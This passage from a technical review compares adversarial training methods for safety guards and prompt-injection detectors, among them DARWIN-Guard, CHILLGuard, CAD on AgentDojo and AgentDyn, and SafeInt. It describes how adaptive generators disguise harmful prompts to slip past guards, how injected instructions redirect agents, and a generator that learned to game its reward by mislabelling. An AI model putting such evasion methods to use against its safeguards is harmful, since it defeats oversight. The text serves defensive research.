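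For the adaptive part, Ilin and colleagues started with a trained guard, computed its loss on every training example, and discarded the 20% with the highest loss, which were likely to be mislabelled. From the rest, they selected examples with above-average loss as "hard but learnable". They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter generator on these examples, used it to write 10,000 new texts, and trained the guard further on those texts.

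This stage raised F1 on three of the four test sets, including WildGuard's, but lowered it by 11 points on ToxicChat. AUPR on ToxicChat rose, so the guard ranked prompts better overall but its threshold no longer suited them. A new threshold might have recovered some of the loss. On HarmBench, which contains only harmful prompts, F1 rose from 0.839 to 0.874. The guard therefore caught about 78% of them instead of 72%, but this test can't measure false alarms.

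The researchers then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, with the guard's loss as the reward. The published formula sums over a vocabulary, as the loss of a language model would, but the text describes the classifier's loss. For a text $x$ that the generator wrote in response to a request for label $y$, that loss is

$$r(x,y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the guard gives to the requested label. If the generator writes a harmful text on request and the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of only 5%, the reward is about 3.0. At 95%, it is about 0.05. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each reward with the average for its batch and makes texts with above-average rewards more likely. A penalty limits how far the generator drifts from its earlier version.

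The reward has a serious flaw, because it is valid only if the generator wrote what it was asked to write. If the generator produces a harmful text when asked for a safe one, and the guard correctly gives "safe" a probability of 3%, the reward is about 3.5. The generator learned to do this. Ilin and colleagues read its output and found unsafe texts in response to requests for safe ones, and the reverse. Training on these texts taught the guard the wrong answers, and after two rounds its F1 and AUPR on ToxicChat were both lower than before the generator was introduced.

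Two other reinforcement learning methods, PPO and REINFORCE, constrained the generator less and made it collapse quickly. Published samples from the collapsed generator contain long runs of repeated words and symbols. The researchers found that the guard needed at least three passes through its data before the generator started adapting, because otherwise the generator could exploit the guard's weaknesses with trivial examples. They report that gains from fine-tuning the generator levelled off after one iteration.

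*Fence* (2026) uses a second model that tries to tell the generator's texts from real ones, and its explanations guide changes to the generator's instructions. This makes the training data more realistic, but it does not direct the data towards the guard's weaknesses, because the generator is not rewarded for causing the guard to make errors.

### DARWIN-Guard

The 8-billion-parameter DARWIN-Guard judges only user prompts. According to its model card, ZJU-Safety's *DARWIN Guard*, it started from Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and learned from its own failures on disguised prompts. Its generator, DARWIN-Attack, adapts by adding to a pool of ways to disguise text and learning which ones work on the current guard. The language model that writes the prompts stays the same.

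For each source prompt, the generator makes up to 20 attempts, and training uses the first one that causes an error, meaning that the guard labels a harmful prompt "safe" or a harmless one "unsafe". Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, then compares the disguised prompt with its source and rejects it if the task or the correct label has changed. Prompts that pass this check keep their source's label.

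Each round uses 500 examples: 25 disguised harmful prompts, 225 disguised harmless ones, and the plain version of each. If every example counts equally, the guard minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{20}\big[\bar L(H',1) + \bar L(H,1)\big] + \tfrac{9}{20}\big[\bar L(B',0) + \bar L(B,0)\big]$$

Here $H$ and $B$ are the plain harmful and harmless prompts, $H'$ and $B'$ are their disguised versions, and $\bar L$ is the average loss against the correct label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The guard trains on the 500 examples once and starts the next round from the resulting weights.

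The disguised harmless prompts keep the guard from learning to flag every disguised prompt, as the Granite Guardian models seem to have done with look-alike symbols. In DARWIN-Guard's training, 10% of the disguised prompts and 10% of the plain ones are harmful, so a disguise gives no information about the label. The plain prompts help the guard stay accurate on ordinary text.

The guard may still learn a subtler shortcut, because the selection keeps harmful prompts whose disguised wording leads it to classify them as safe, and harmless prompts whose wording leads it to classify them as harmful. It could learn to reverse its response to particular styles without getting better at judging the requests themselves. Applying each style equally often to harmful and harmless prompts would make this less likely.

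### Detection and false alarms

ZJU-Safety reports that DARWIN-Guard caught an average of 91.6% of harmful prompts across 12 benchmarks, compared with 85.9% for Qwen3Guard and 87.2% for the next-best guard, YuFeng-XGuard. The gain over Qwen3Guard was more than 10 points on two collections of jailbreak-related prompts, but only 2.8 points, from 80.4% to 83.2%, on JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks found in real use. These prompts come from other research teams, which makes them a better test than the generator's own output. They may still overlap somewhat with what the guard was trained on, because the developers took some of the generator's techniques from public sources.

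The developers later reported an average of 95.0% on a revised set of nine benchmarks. Much of that increase comes from the change in benchmarks. Eight of the nine were in the original set, and DARWIN-Guard already averaged 93.7% on those eight.

On 11 sets of harmless text, mainly school science questions, reading comprehension and news, DARWIN-Guard and Qwen3Guard both had an average pass rate of 100.0%, and the lowest average among the seven guards was 98.9%. These texts are too easy to show whether training made DARWIN-Guard stricter. The developers also tested harmless prompts from XSTest and JailbreakBench that resemble harmful ones, and report that DARWIN-Guard did best on them. The most direct check on over-blocking would be how often the guard flags disguised harmless prompts, which make up 45% of its training data, but neither test measures this.

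High detection of plain prompts provides little protection against a generator that adapts. Qwen3Guard caught 98.2% of the requests in HarmBench, but DARWIN-Attack got disguised versions of 99.7% of them past it within 60 attempts each, and needed 2.5 attempts on average. An attempt counted as a success only if another model judged that the disguised prompt still made the original request. With a different judge, the success rate was 99.2%, so the result does not depend much on the choice of judge.

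The developers also saved the generator and guard at several stages and tested them against each other. A generator with 150 techniques got 84% of its requests past the guard saved when the pool had only 50 techniques. The earliest guard let through 54% of disguises from families excluded from training, and the latest let through 26%. This is good evidence that training helped with unfamiliar disguises, but the test texts were fixed in advance, and an attacker who could try again after each failure would probably do better.

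### What adaptation adds to a fixed generator

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHILLGuard*, separately measured how much a Chinese guard gained from adapting the generator. They trained the guard on 405,007 texts, then had a generator rewrite each text four times. The first round was ordinary augmentation because the generator had not yet been adapted. They then trained the generator to prefer rewrites that had fooled the guard and that the generator itself had scored highly for quality. For the second round, they replaced the first set of rewrites with the adapted generator's and trained a new guard from the same starting model.

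| Guard size | F1, no rewrites | Original generator | Adapted, standard training | Adapted, adjusted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 63.8 | 77.4 | 72.6 | 82.7 |
| 4 billion | 79.9 | 85.5 | 88.5 | 89.4 |
| 8 billion | 78.9 | 84.4 | 88.9 | 89.8 |

Training on rewrites from the original generator raised scores by 5.5 to 13.6 points. Adapting the generator added another 4 to 5 points in the best version, which adjusts the penalty on its drift according to how well the generator already separates preferred from rejected rewrites. With a constant penalty, adaptation helped the two larger guards but lowered the smallest one's score by nearly 5 points. Yu and colleagues ran this comparison only on their own test set, which came from the same pipeline as the training data, so the gains may be smaller on other text.

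*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar, earlier system, DuoGuard, to make up for a shortage of safety data in French, Spanish and German. The generator rewrites each seed text eight times, and only the rewrites that the guard gets wrong join the training set. The generator's reward is the guard's loss on the seed's label, almost the same as in Apple's system. The guard improved substantially in all three languages after the first iteration, before the generator had adapted, so much of that gain came from having more text in those languages and selecting the guard's errors.

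Deng and colleagues also prove that the process can converge to a Nash equilibrium, where neither the generator nor the guard can do better by changing alone. Their objective is

$$\min_{p_\theta} \max_{p_\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde x)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(p_\phi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $p_\phi$ is the generator, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its original version, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from it. The proof requires a very large $\beta$. One of its conditions is that every possible text has at least a minimum probability of appearing, and this minimum can't exceed one divided by the number of possible texts. Combined with the other conditions, this means that $\beta$ must be more than eight times the number of possible texts. With such a penalty, the generator would hardly adapt at all. The proof also assumes that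 rewriting preserves the correct label. It therefore offers little assurance about systems like Apple's, where the generator moved freely and changed the labels.

### Wrong labels, narrow attacks and forgetting

Selecting texts that the guard appears to get wrong also selects mislabelled ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 rewrites (2%) are mislabelled because their meaning has changed, and that the guard judges the actual meaning correctly 95% of the time. It will disagree with the label on about 49 of the correctly labelled texts and 19 of the mislabelled ones, so mislabelled texts make up 28% of the apparent errors. If the guard's accuracy rises to 99%, they make up 67%. Labels therefore need stricter checks as the guard improves, and the growing share of mislabelled texts may help to explain why later rounds can do harm.

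Ilin and colleagues found such errors by reading samples but did not report how often they occurred. DARWIN-Guard's filter targets these errors, but its developers do not report how often the filter is wrong. Even a low failure rate could matter, because the filter receives mostly prompts that have already caused an apparent error.

A generator may also find one type of text that works and keep producing it. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes an earlier study, AdvGRPO, in which attacks became less diverse as the attacker and defender trained together. The defender then has fewer kinds of failures to learn from. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), examines possible causes, including a reward that depends only on success.

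In that experiment, the attacker writes 16 texts for each harmful behaviour. Each text's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes texts like the successes more likely, even if all four use the same idea, because the reward is no higher for a different idea. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and those texts provide no training signal.

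Ilin and colleagues saw the extreme form of this problem when the generator collapsed into repetition, but they did not measure diversity in the rounds that ran normally. DARWIN-Attack keeps its pool of techniques varied by removing those that closely resemble others already in it. However, training uses the first disguise that works, so a few effective techniques could still supply most of the examples.

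A guard may also forget earlier disguises as it learns new ones. In DARWIN's tests, later guards still resisted the generator's earlier versions. The plain prompts in every round and the low learning rate may help. Deng and colleagues reduce the risk by adding each round's errors to a growing dataset and retraining the guard from its base model. Ilin and colleagues did not test for forgetting. The fall in F1 on ToxicChat could be a sign of it, because their guard had trained on ToxicChat before the 10,000 generated texts. But a shift in scores relative to the threshold would also lower F1.

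A model trained to resist one adapting generator may not resist another. DARWIN's generator succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests, with an average of 3 to 21 attempts, against four language models that two other projects, MAGIC and LSA, had trained against adapting attackers. These were chat models, not guards, but the same concern applies to DARWIN-Guard, whose training errors all came from one generator.

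### The cost of a round

The number of texts and guard verdicts per round varies widely between systems. The figures for Deng and colleagues are based on the assumption that they rewrote each of their roughly 2.06 million seed texts once, in a single language.

| System | Guard size (parameters) | Texts generated per round | Guard verdicts per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilin and colleagues | 0.3 billion | 10,000, plus those written during reinforcement learning | One per training text, or one per text during reinforcement learning |
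| DARWIN-Guard | 8 billion | 250 to 5,000, plus failed searches | The same |
| Yu and colleagues | 1.7 to 8 billion | About 1.6 million | About 1.6 million when adapting the generator |
| Deng and colleagues | 0.5 billion | About 16.5 million | About 16.5 million |

DARWIN-Guard uses 250 disguised examples per round, each of which took between 1 and 20 attempts, so 20 rounds come to between 5,000 and 100,000 generated texts. The true number is higher because some searches find no error and the filter rejects some of the prompts that do cause one. Each candidate that reaches the filter also requires a call to a 31-billion-parameter model, nearly four times the size of the guard.

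As training succeeds, the generator should need more attempts to find each useful example. If each attempt has a 40% chance of causing an error, the generator needs 2.5 attempts on average. If the chance falls to 5%, it needs 20 on average, and about 36% of source prompts will yield no useful example in 20 attempts.

Generating the texts takes longer than classifying them, because the generator has 16 times as many parameters as the guard and must produce each text token by token. Deng and colleagues' guard takes about 16 milliseconds per text, so 16.5 million verdicts would take roughly 76 hours one at a time, and far less in batches.

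## Perturbed features or paraphrased text: a test on a prompt-injection detector

Adversarial training can perturb a classifier's feature vector, the list of numbers that represents a text, instead of generating new text. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) trained a detector both with perturbed feature vectors and with paraphrases from a language model. The two methods gave nearly the same results at the settings that left the protected system useful.

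### A detector that reads sentences in context

Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent acts on them as if its user had given them. The detector, CAD (context-aware detection), checks this material sentence by sentence, deletes the sentences it classifies as malicious, and passes the rest to the agent.

Whether an instruction is malicious depends on where it appears. A request to pay 50 euros into an account is normal in a bill the user wants to pay, but suspicious in a restaurant review. CAD therefore describes each sentence in two ways. Let $q$ be the user's request, $s$ the document, $s_j$ the sentence, $s_{-j}$ the document without that sentence, and $\phi$ an encoder that turns any text into 1,024 numbers. The feature vector is

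$$x_j = \big[\, \phi(s_j)\,,\; \phi(q, s) - \phi(q, s_{-j}) \,\big]$$

The first half represents the sentence alone, and the second half measures how much the sentence changes the representation of the request and document together. A small network, $g_\theta$, converts these 2,048 numbers into a probability that the sentence is malicious, with a default threshold of 0.5.

The encoder is an existing model that stays fixed, so training changes only the small network, which has about 560,000 parameters. The encoder runs $2n+1$ times for a document with $n$ sentences, but Liu and colleagues found that CAD added at most 5% to an agent's average running time.

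A language model wrote the training documents, user requests and malicious instructions, working from a few examples in the benchmark introduced in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). This produced 24,665 labelled sentences.

### Two sources of harder examples

Both methods start from the same trained detector and train it for three more passes through the data. The loss combines the original examples with harder ones:

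$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on the harder examples and less on ordinary accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained separate detectors with nine values of $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.4. For a malicious sentence, the two versions of the second term are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feature}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(x_j + \delta),\, 1\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{para}} = \mathbb{E}_{r}\, L\big(g_\theta(x_j^{(r)}),\, 1\big)$$

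In the feature-space version, $\delta$ is a perturbation that may change each number in the feature vector by at most $\epsilon$. The limit $\epsilon$ is a quarter of the average absolute value in the relevant half of the vector, so the whole perturbation is at most about a quarter as long as a typical vector. In the paraphrase version, $x_j^{(r)}$ is the feature vector of the sentence after rewrite $r$.

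To approximate the worst disturbance, the training program starts from a random one, $\eta$, within the limits. It then computes the gradient of the loss, takes one step in the direction that increases the loss, and cuts off anything beyond the limit:

$$\delta = \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\eta + 1.25\,\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla L)\big)$$

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and the loss rises as one number in the vector grows. If the random start adds 0.004 to that number, the step of 0.0125 brings the total to 0.0165, which the program cuts to 0.01. If the random start subtracts 0.006, the step brings the total to 0.0065, which is within the limit. The program does this for all 2,048 numbers at once and repeats it for every batch, so the disturbances adapt as the detector's weaknesses change.

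The search takes little compute because the small network is differentiable. One forward pass and one backward pass show which way to change every number, and the encoder does not have to run again. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that, in experiments on image classifiers, a single step from a random start worked about as well as slower, many-step searches. An epoch of this training took about as much compute as two ordinary epochs.

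The single-step shortcut can fail when the permitted disturbance is large. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports one test in which accuracy under attack was 22.2% after single-step training and 30.7% after training with a ten-step search. Liu and colleagues used one disturbance size and one step, so longer searches might produce harder examples and a more robust detector.

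For the paraphrase version, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote each malicious instruction up to 21 times, in seven styles, without changing its goal. Liu and colleagues put each rewrite into the original document and recomputed the features. They generated the paraphrases once, before training, and did not select those that fooled the detector. They call both methods adversarial training, but the paraphrase version is closer to data augmentation. Its language model never adapts to the detector, unlike the generators in DARWIN-Guard and similar systems.

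In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) searched over real text instead. They were training an agent's own language model to ignore injected instructions, and they tried 240 candidates for each training example.

### When a disturbed vector matches no text

The feature-space search can change each number in the feature vector independently, whereas rewording a sentence can change the vector only in ways that the encoder produces. The search can therefore alter the half that represents the sentence alone while barely changing the half that represents the sentence's effect on the document, a combination that may not occur in any real sentence. Rewording a malicious sentence also changes the features of the harmless sentences around it, because they share a document. Only the paraphrase version includes this effect.

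*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) perturbed word embeddings to improve accuracy on unaltered text. The paper states that the method is not meant as a defence against an adversary, because a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word.

Evidence from malware detection is more encouraging. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) studied PDF malware classifiers in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. Adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, but a search that changes feature values directly can record both an added object and a smaller file. Training on such impossible combinations of features still protected classifiers that used a file's content, but did little for those that used its structure.

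The structural classifiers became robust once Tong and colleagues held constant the features that an attacker could not change without disabling the malware. Classifiers trained this way also withstood several kinds of real attack, while those trained on one real attack were fragile against others. Unrealistic examples can therefore help, depending on the features.

### The two benchmarks

AgentDojo places an agent in a simulated environment with tools such as email or a bank account. Liu and colleagues used its Banking, Slack and Travel suites, which together have 57 tasks and 389 task-attack combinations. The same suites supplied the examples for CAD's training data, so AgentDojo is a relatively easy test.

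*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of generalisation because none of CAD's training data was derived from it. It contains 60 tasks and 560 attack cases involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. Every task requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction in outside text, such as a request to log in before paying, so a detector that deletes all instructions will stop the agent from finishing the task.

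Both benchmarks have three measures: the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share of attack cases in which it still completes the user's task, and the share of attack cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. The static evaluation uses a fixed injected message, while the adaptive evaluation searches for injected text that succeeds against the defended agent.

The following results are for GPT-4o-mini as the agent and are averages over the three suites in each benchmark.

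| Benchmark and defence | Completed, no attack | Completed, static | Attack success, static | Completed, adaptive | Attack success, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, none | 65.8% | 43.3% | 59.6% | 42.1% | 52.5% |
| AgentDojo, original CAD | 57.6% | 50.6% | 0.0% | 49.1% | 8.0% |
| AgentDyn, none | 46.7% | 35.7% | 50.0% | 30.3% | 35.1% |
| AgentDyn, original CAD | 36.7% | 27.3% | 3.5% | 18.5% | 8.6% |

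On AgentDojo, CAD already stopped every static attack, so further training could improve only its result against adaptive attacks. Another detector, PIGuard, also stopped every static attack there but let 26.7% of adaptive attacks succeed.

The adaptive search runs for only six rounds, and it succeeded less often than the fixed message did against the undefended agent. CAD's figures of 8% to 9% therefore probably understate what a more persistent attacker could achieve.

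CAD's use of context mattered most on AgentDyn. With the full version of CAD, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks when there was no attack. This fell to 28.3% when CAD's input left out the user's request, and to 16.7% when it left out the surrounding sentences.

### What each increase in α buys

The next table shows the trade-off on AgentDojo under adaptive attack. Each figure for a nonzero $\alpha$ is an average over three training runs with different random seeds.

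| α | Feature: completed, no attack | Feature: completed, attacked | Feature: attack success | Paraphrase: completed, no attack | Paraphrase: completed, attacked | Paraphrase: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original CAD) | 57.6% | 49.1% | 8.0% | 57.6% | 49.1% | 8.0% |
| 0.001 | 58.3% | 50.2% | 7.6% | 58.8% | 50.2% | 8.1% |
| 0.005 | 57.7% | 48.2% | 6.6% | 57.1% | 48.8% | 6.6% |
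| 0.01 | 49.4% | 40.3% | 4.2% | 50.5% | 42.4% | 3.8% |
| 0.05 | 44.0% | 35.4% | 2.1% | 41.7% | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 44.0% | 34.2% | 1.9% | 24.6% | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.4 | 41.5% | 32.6% | 2.1% | 20.5% | 16.5% | 0.0% |

With feature-space training, raising $\alpha$ to 0.005 lowers attack success by 1.4 points and barely reduces the agent's task completion rate without an attack. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.01 lowers attack success by another 2.5 points, but also lowers task completion by 8.3 points. Going from 0.01 to 0.05 lowers attack success by a further 2.0 points and task completion by 5.4 points. Raising $\alpha$ above 0.05 brings no consistent gain.

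With paraphrases, attack success falls to zero at $\alpha = 0.05$. Task completion under attack also falls by a third, from 49.1% to 32.8%, though Liu and colleagues describe the tradeoff as modest. Raising $\alpha$ further to 0.1 lowers task completion without an attack by another 17 points and cannot reduce attack success any further.

A weight of 1% on the harder examples probably has so much effect because the original detector already fits its training data well. If its average loss were 0.005 on the original examples and 2 on the harder ones, the harder examples would contribute four times as much to the total loss at $\alpha = 0.01$.

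The averages also hide large differences between suites. When $\alpha$ rises from 0.005 to 0.01 in the paraphrase version, the entire drop in task completion without an attack comes from Travel, where completion falls from 50% to 30%. In Banking, paraphrase training with $\alpha = 0.05$ lowers adaptive attack success from 5.6% to zero, and the agent completes as many tasks as before. At the same setting, task completion falls to 12% in Travel and 5% in the GitHub suite of AgentDyn. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing $\alpha$ separately for each use.

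### Training or a lower threshold

A developer can also make a detector stricter without further training by lowering its threshold. Liu and colleagues tested the original detector at thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Changing the threshold had little effect on AgentDojo, where adaptive attack success stayed between 7.3% and 8.0% and the agent completed 58% to 60% of tasks when there was no attack. Training with $\alpha = 0.01$, by contrast, roughly halved attack success.

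The results on AgentDyn are less clear.

| Detector | Completed, no attack | Completed, static | Attack success, static | Completed, adaptive | Attack success, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, threshold 0.25 | 18.3% | 15.4% | 3.3% | 14.0% | 6.9% |
| Original, threshold 0.5 | 36.7% | 27.3% | 3.5% | 18.5% | 8.6% |
| Original, threshold 0.75 | 23.3% | 22.2% | 5.0% | 19.3% | 10.3% |
| Feature, α = 0.001 | 27.3% | 22.4% | 2.9% | 18.6% | 10.7% |
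| Paraphrase, α = 0.001 | 27.8% | 22.6% | 3.1% | 19.1% | 10.4% |
| Feature, α = 0.01 | 24.7% | 20.4% | 1.9% | 16.7% | 6.9% |
| Paraphrase, α = 0.01 | 26.1% | 20.8% | 1.5% | 16.1% | 6.5% |
| Feature, α = 0.05 | 7.0% | 7.4% | 1.2% | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase, α = 0.05 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 1.6% |

Feature-space training with $\alpha = 0.01$ and setting the original detector's threshold to 0.25 both give an adaptive attack success rate of 6.9%. The trained detector stops more static attacks than the original at that threshold, and it lets the agent complete about four more of the 60 tasks when there is no attack. This suggests that training did more than make the detector stricter. But compared with the original detector at its default threshold, training lowers task completion by 12 points and adaptive attack success by only 1.7 points.

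The default result is puzzling because the agent completed fewer tasks at a threshold of 0.75 (23.3%) than at 0.5 (36.7%), a difference of eight tasks. For the same text, the higher threshold deletes only sentences that the lower one would also delete, so the agent should complete at least as many tasks. Variation between training seeds is too small to explain the difference, so the runs probably differed in some other way, such as in the agent's own choices. The comparison with the default may therefore overstate how much training reduces task completion.

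A similar drop appears at $\alpha = 0.001$, where the harder examples have only a thousandth of the weight. Some of the drop may come from the three extra passes of training, which the detector at $\alpha = 0$ did not get. Training that detector for three more passes on the original data alone would show how much the extra passes matter.

Three thresholds are also too few for a fair comparison. Networks like this one often give probabilities very close to 0 or 1, so it might take a threshold of 0.01 to match the strictness of the more heavily trained detectors. Liu and colleagues do not report how many harmless sentences each detector deleted. With that figure, a developer could set every detector to delete the same share of harmless sentences and then compare attack success.

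Raising $\alpha$ may partly have the same effect as lowering the threshold. The paper's general formula includes harmless sentences in the adversarial term, but its description of the training protocol defines that term as a loss on evasion examples, which are all malicious. If the term left out harmless sentences, a larger $\alpha$ would push the detector towards classifying everything as malicious. Giving the same extra weight to unperturbed malicious sentences would be a useful control.

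### Differences between the methods and between seeds

Liu and colleagues trained the original detector with four seeds, and its adaptive attack success on AgentDojo had a 95% confidence interval of 6.4% to 9.7%. Both methods reached 6.6% at $\alpha = 0.005$, which lies inside this interval and so may not be a real improvement. Their results at $\alpha = 0.01$, 4.2% and 3.8%, are clearly better.

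The three seeds for each trained version started from the same original detector, so they vary less than three detectors trained from scratch would. This makes a difference between the two methods more likely to exceed the variation between seeds, but the methods are still hard to tell apart up to $\alpha = 0.01$. At that value on AgentDojo, paraphrase training has a small advantage in tasks completed under static attack (42.3% compared with 40.7%), which exceeds the variation between seeds. The differences in adaptive attack success and in tasks completed without an attack fall within that variation. On AgentDyn, no difference at this value clearly exceeds it.

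At higher values of $\alpha$, the methods differ by more than the variation between seeds. At $\alpha = 0.05$ on AgentDojo, no adaptive attacks succeed after paraphrase training, compared with 2.1% after feature-space training, but the agent completes 2.6 percentage points fewer tasks under attack. From $\alpha = 0.1$ upwards, feature-space training preserves far more of the agent's ability to complete tasks. On AgentDyn without an attack, the agent completes no tasks after paraphrase training and 5% to 7% after feature-space training, which is still too low to be useful.

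In tests with two other agents, at $\alpha = 0.01$, the two methods performed similarly. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, adaptive attack success fell from 10.5% to 4.4% after feature-space training and to 4.7% after paraphrase training, and the agent completed slightly more tasks than before when there was no attack. With Qwen3-235B, attack success fell from 16.1% to 10.2% with both methods. On AgentDyn, both methods again substantially reduced task completion, and Gemini's rate without an attack fell from 21.7% to 10.0%.

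The collapse under heavy paraphrase training may come from the choice of which examples to paraphrase. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the malicious sentences, even though some of the seven styles resemble ordinary polite or procedural writing. Rewriting harmless sentences in the same styles, as Karne did for Qwen3Guard, might reduce the damage from paraphrase training.

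## SafeInt: aligning disguised and plain harmful requests across layers

SafeInt changes the hidden states of the protected model itself and uses no separate guard, whereas CAD reads the output of a fixed encoder. Many chat models refuse a harmful request in plain form but answer a disguised version of it. *SafeInt* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the model's hidden states for disguised requests, which lie outside the region that triggers a refusal. SafeInt moves these states into that region.

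SafeInt stopped nearly all the attacks in its developers' tests, but they did not test it on disguised harmless requests. A developer could use the same idea to train a separate guard, though no one appears to have published an experiment that does this.

### Choosing where to intervene

Wu and colleagues first trained a simple classifier at each layer of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each classifier used the hidden state of a prompt's last token to sort the prompt into one of three groups: safe, plain harmful or disguised harmful. The training set had 128 prompts per group, and all the disguises were suffixes found by an automated search.

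The classifiers were more than 95% accurate from about the tenth layer onwards on new prompts with the same kind of disguise. When the test also included two other kinds of disguise, accuracy stayed above 90% at most layers in three of the models, and mainly in the middle layers in the fourth, Vicuna-7B. Wu and colleagues therefore chose layer 12, without searching for the best layer.

The groups of requests came from different datasets, which weakens this analysis. All the disguised requests came from AdvBench, the plain harmful ones from other collections, and the safe ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The classifiers may partly have learned to recognise the datasets. A test on plain AdvBench requests would have shown how much this mattered.

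### Replacing four coordinates

At layer 12, SafeInt changes the last token's hidden state $h$ as follows:

$$\tilde h = h + U^\top (W h + b - U h)$$

The four rows of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors, so $Uh$ gives the state's coordinates along those directions. The formula replaces these coordinates with the four in $Wh + b$ and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The model's own weights stay fixed, and for a model whose states have 4,096 numbers, the method adds about 33,000 trainable parameters.

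SafeInt applies the same formula to every prompt, without first classifying it as harmful or harmless. It must therefore be trained to produce a large correction for disguised harmful requests and almost none for other prompts. Because the correction depends linearly on $h$, SafeInt in effect contains a linear detector, and a disguised request that doesn't trigger it receives little correction.

By layer 12, attention has gathered information from the whole prompt into the last token. Gamma-Guard's embedding adapter lacks this context. But SafeInt leaves the earlier tokens' states unchanged, and later layers can still use them.

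The training loss therefore measures the effect at a set of later layers, called the alignment layers. Wu and colleagues used layers 15 to 31 for Vicuna, which was not trained with safety-focused reinforcement learning, and only the last layer for Llama 2, which was.

### The losses

The classifier loss uses the probability $P_u$ that a layer's classifier gives to the "plain harmful" group. With $\tilde h_j$ for a disguised request's state after the intervention and $\tilde h_u$ for a plain harmful one's, the loss at each alignment layer is

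$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_u(\tilde h_j)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_u(\tilde h_u)\big]$$

A disguised request contributes 3.9 to the loss if the classifier gives it a 2% probability of being plain harmful, and 0.1 if that probability is 90%. The second term keeps plain harmful requests in their own group.

A classifier trained on a few hundred prompts may draw its boundary in the wrong place, so Wu and colleagues added a contrastive loss. It pulls a state towards some examples and pushes it away from others:

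$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ct}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(\tilde h_j, h_u)/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(\text{sim}(\tilde h_j, k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The sum covers the plain harmful states, which attract $\tilde h_j$, and the safe states and original disguised states, which repel it. Suppose there is one state of each kind, and $\tilde h_j$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the plain harmful state, 0.9 to the original disguised state and 0.5 to the safe state. The loss is then 3.1. Swapping the first two similarities lowers it to 0.07.

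Like SemRoDe, SafeInt aligns groups of texts instead of matching each disguised text to its own original. But SafeInt also uses the labels, which SemRoDe ignores, and takes only plain harmful requests as the target.

The third term, the reconstruction loss, is the mean squared difference between the states before and after the intervention, for safe and plain harmful requests. If the state at layer 12 does not change, every later layer computes what it would have computed without SafeInt. The full objective is

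$$\alpha \sum_{\ell} \big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}^{(\ell)} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ct}}^{(\ell)}\big) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$$

where the sum runs over the alignment layers, $\alpha$ is 0.001, and $\beta$ is 0.01 or 0.1. Training takes a few minutes.

### Attack success and utility

The main tests used Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B with 50 requests from each of two collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was harmful and relevant to the request. The table gives attack success rates for Vicuna on AdvBench. It includes two of the six baselines: Self-Examination, in which the model checks its own response, and SafeDecoding, which uses a second, safety-trained model to adjust the choice of each word.

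| Form of the request | No defence | Self-Examination | SafeDecoding | SafeInt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised suffix | 90% | 12% | 2% | 0% |
| Optimised prompt | 82% | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| Fictional scenario | 64% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten by a model (PAIR) | 54% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Rewritten by a model (TAP) | 84% | 34% | 12% | 8% |
| Translated | 30% | 6% | 12% | 4% |
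| Mean of the six attacks | 67% | 19% | 7% | 3% |

SafeInt was trained only on optimised suffixes, so the other five rows show that it generalises to other disguises. Each request counts for two percentage points, so any single comparison with SafeDecoding is uncertain. Across both collections, however, 17 of 600 attacks succeeded against SafeInt and 46 against SafeDecoding.

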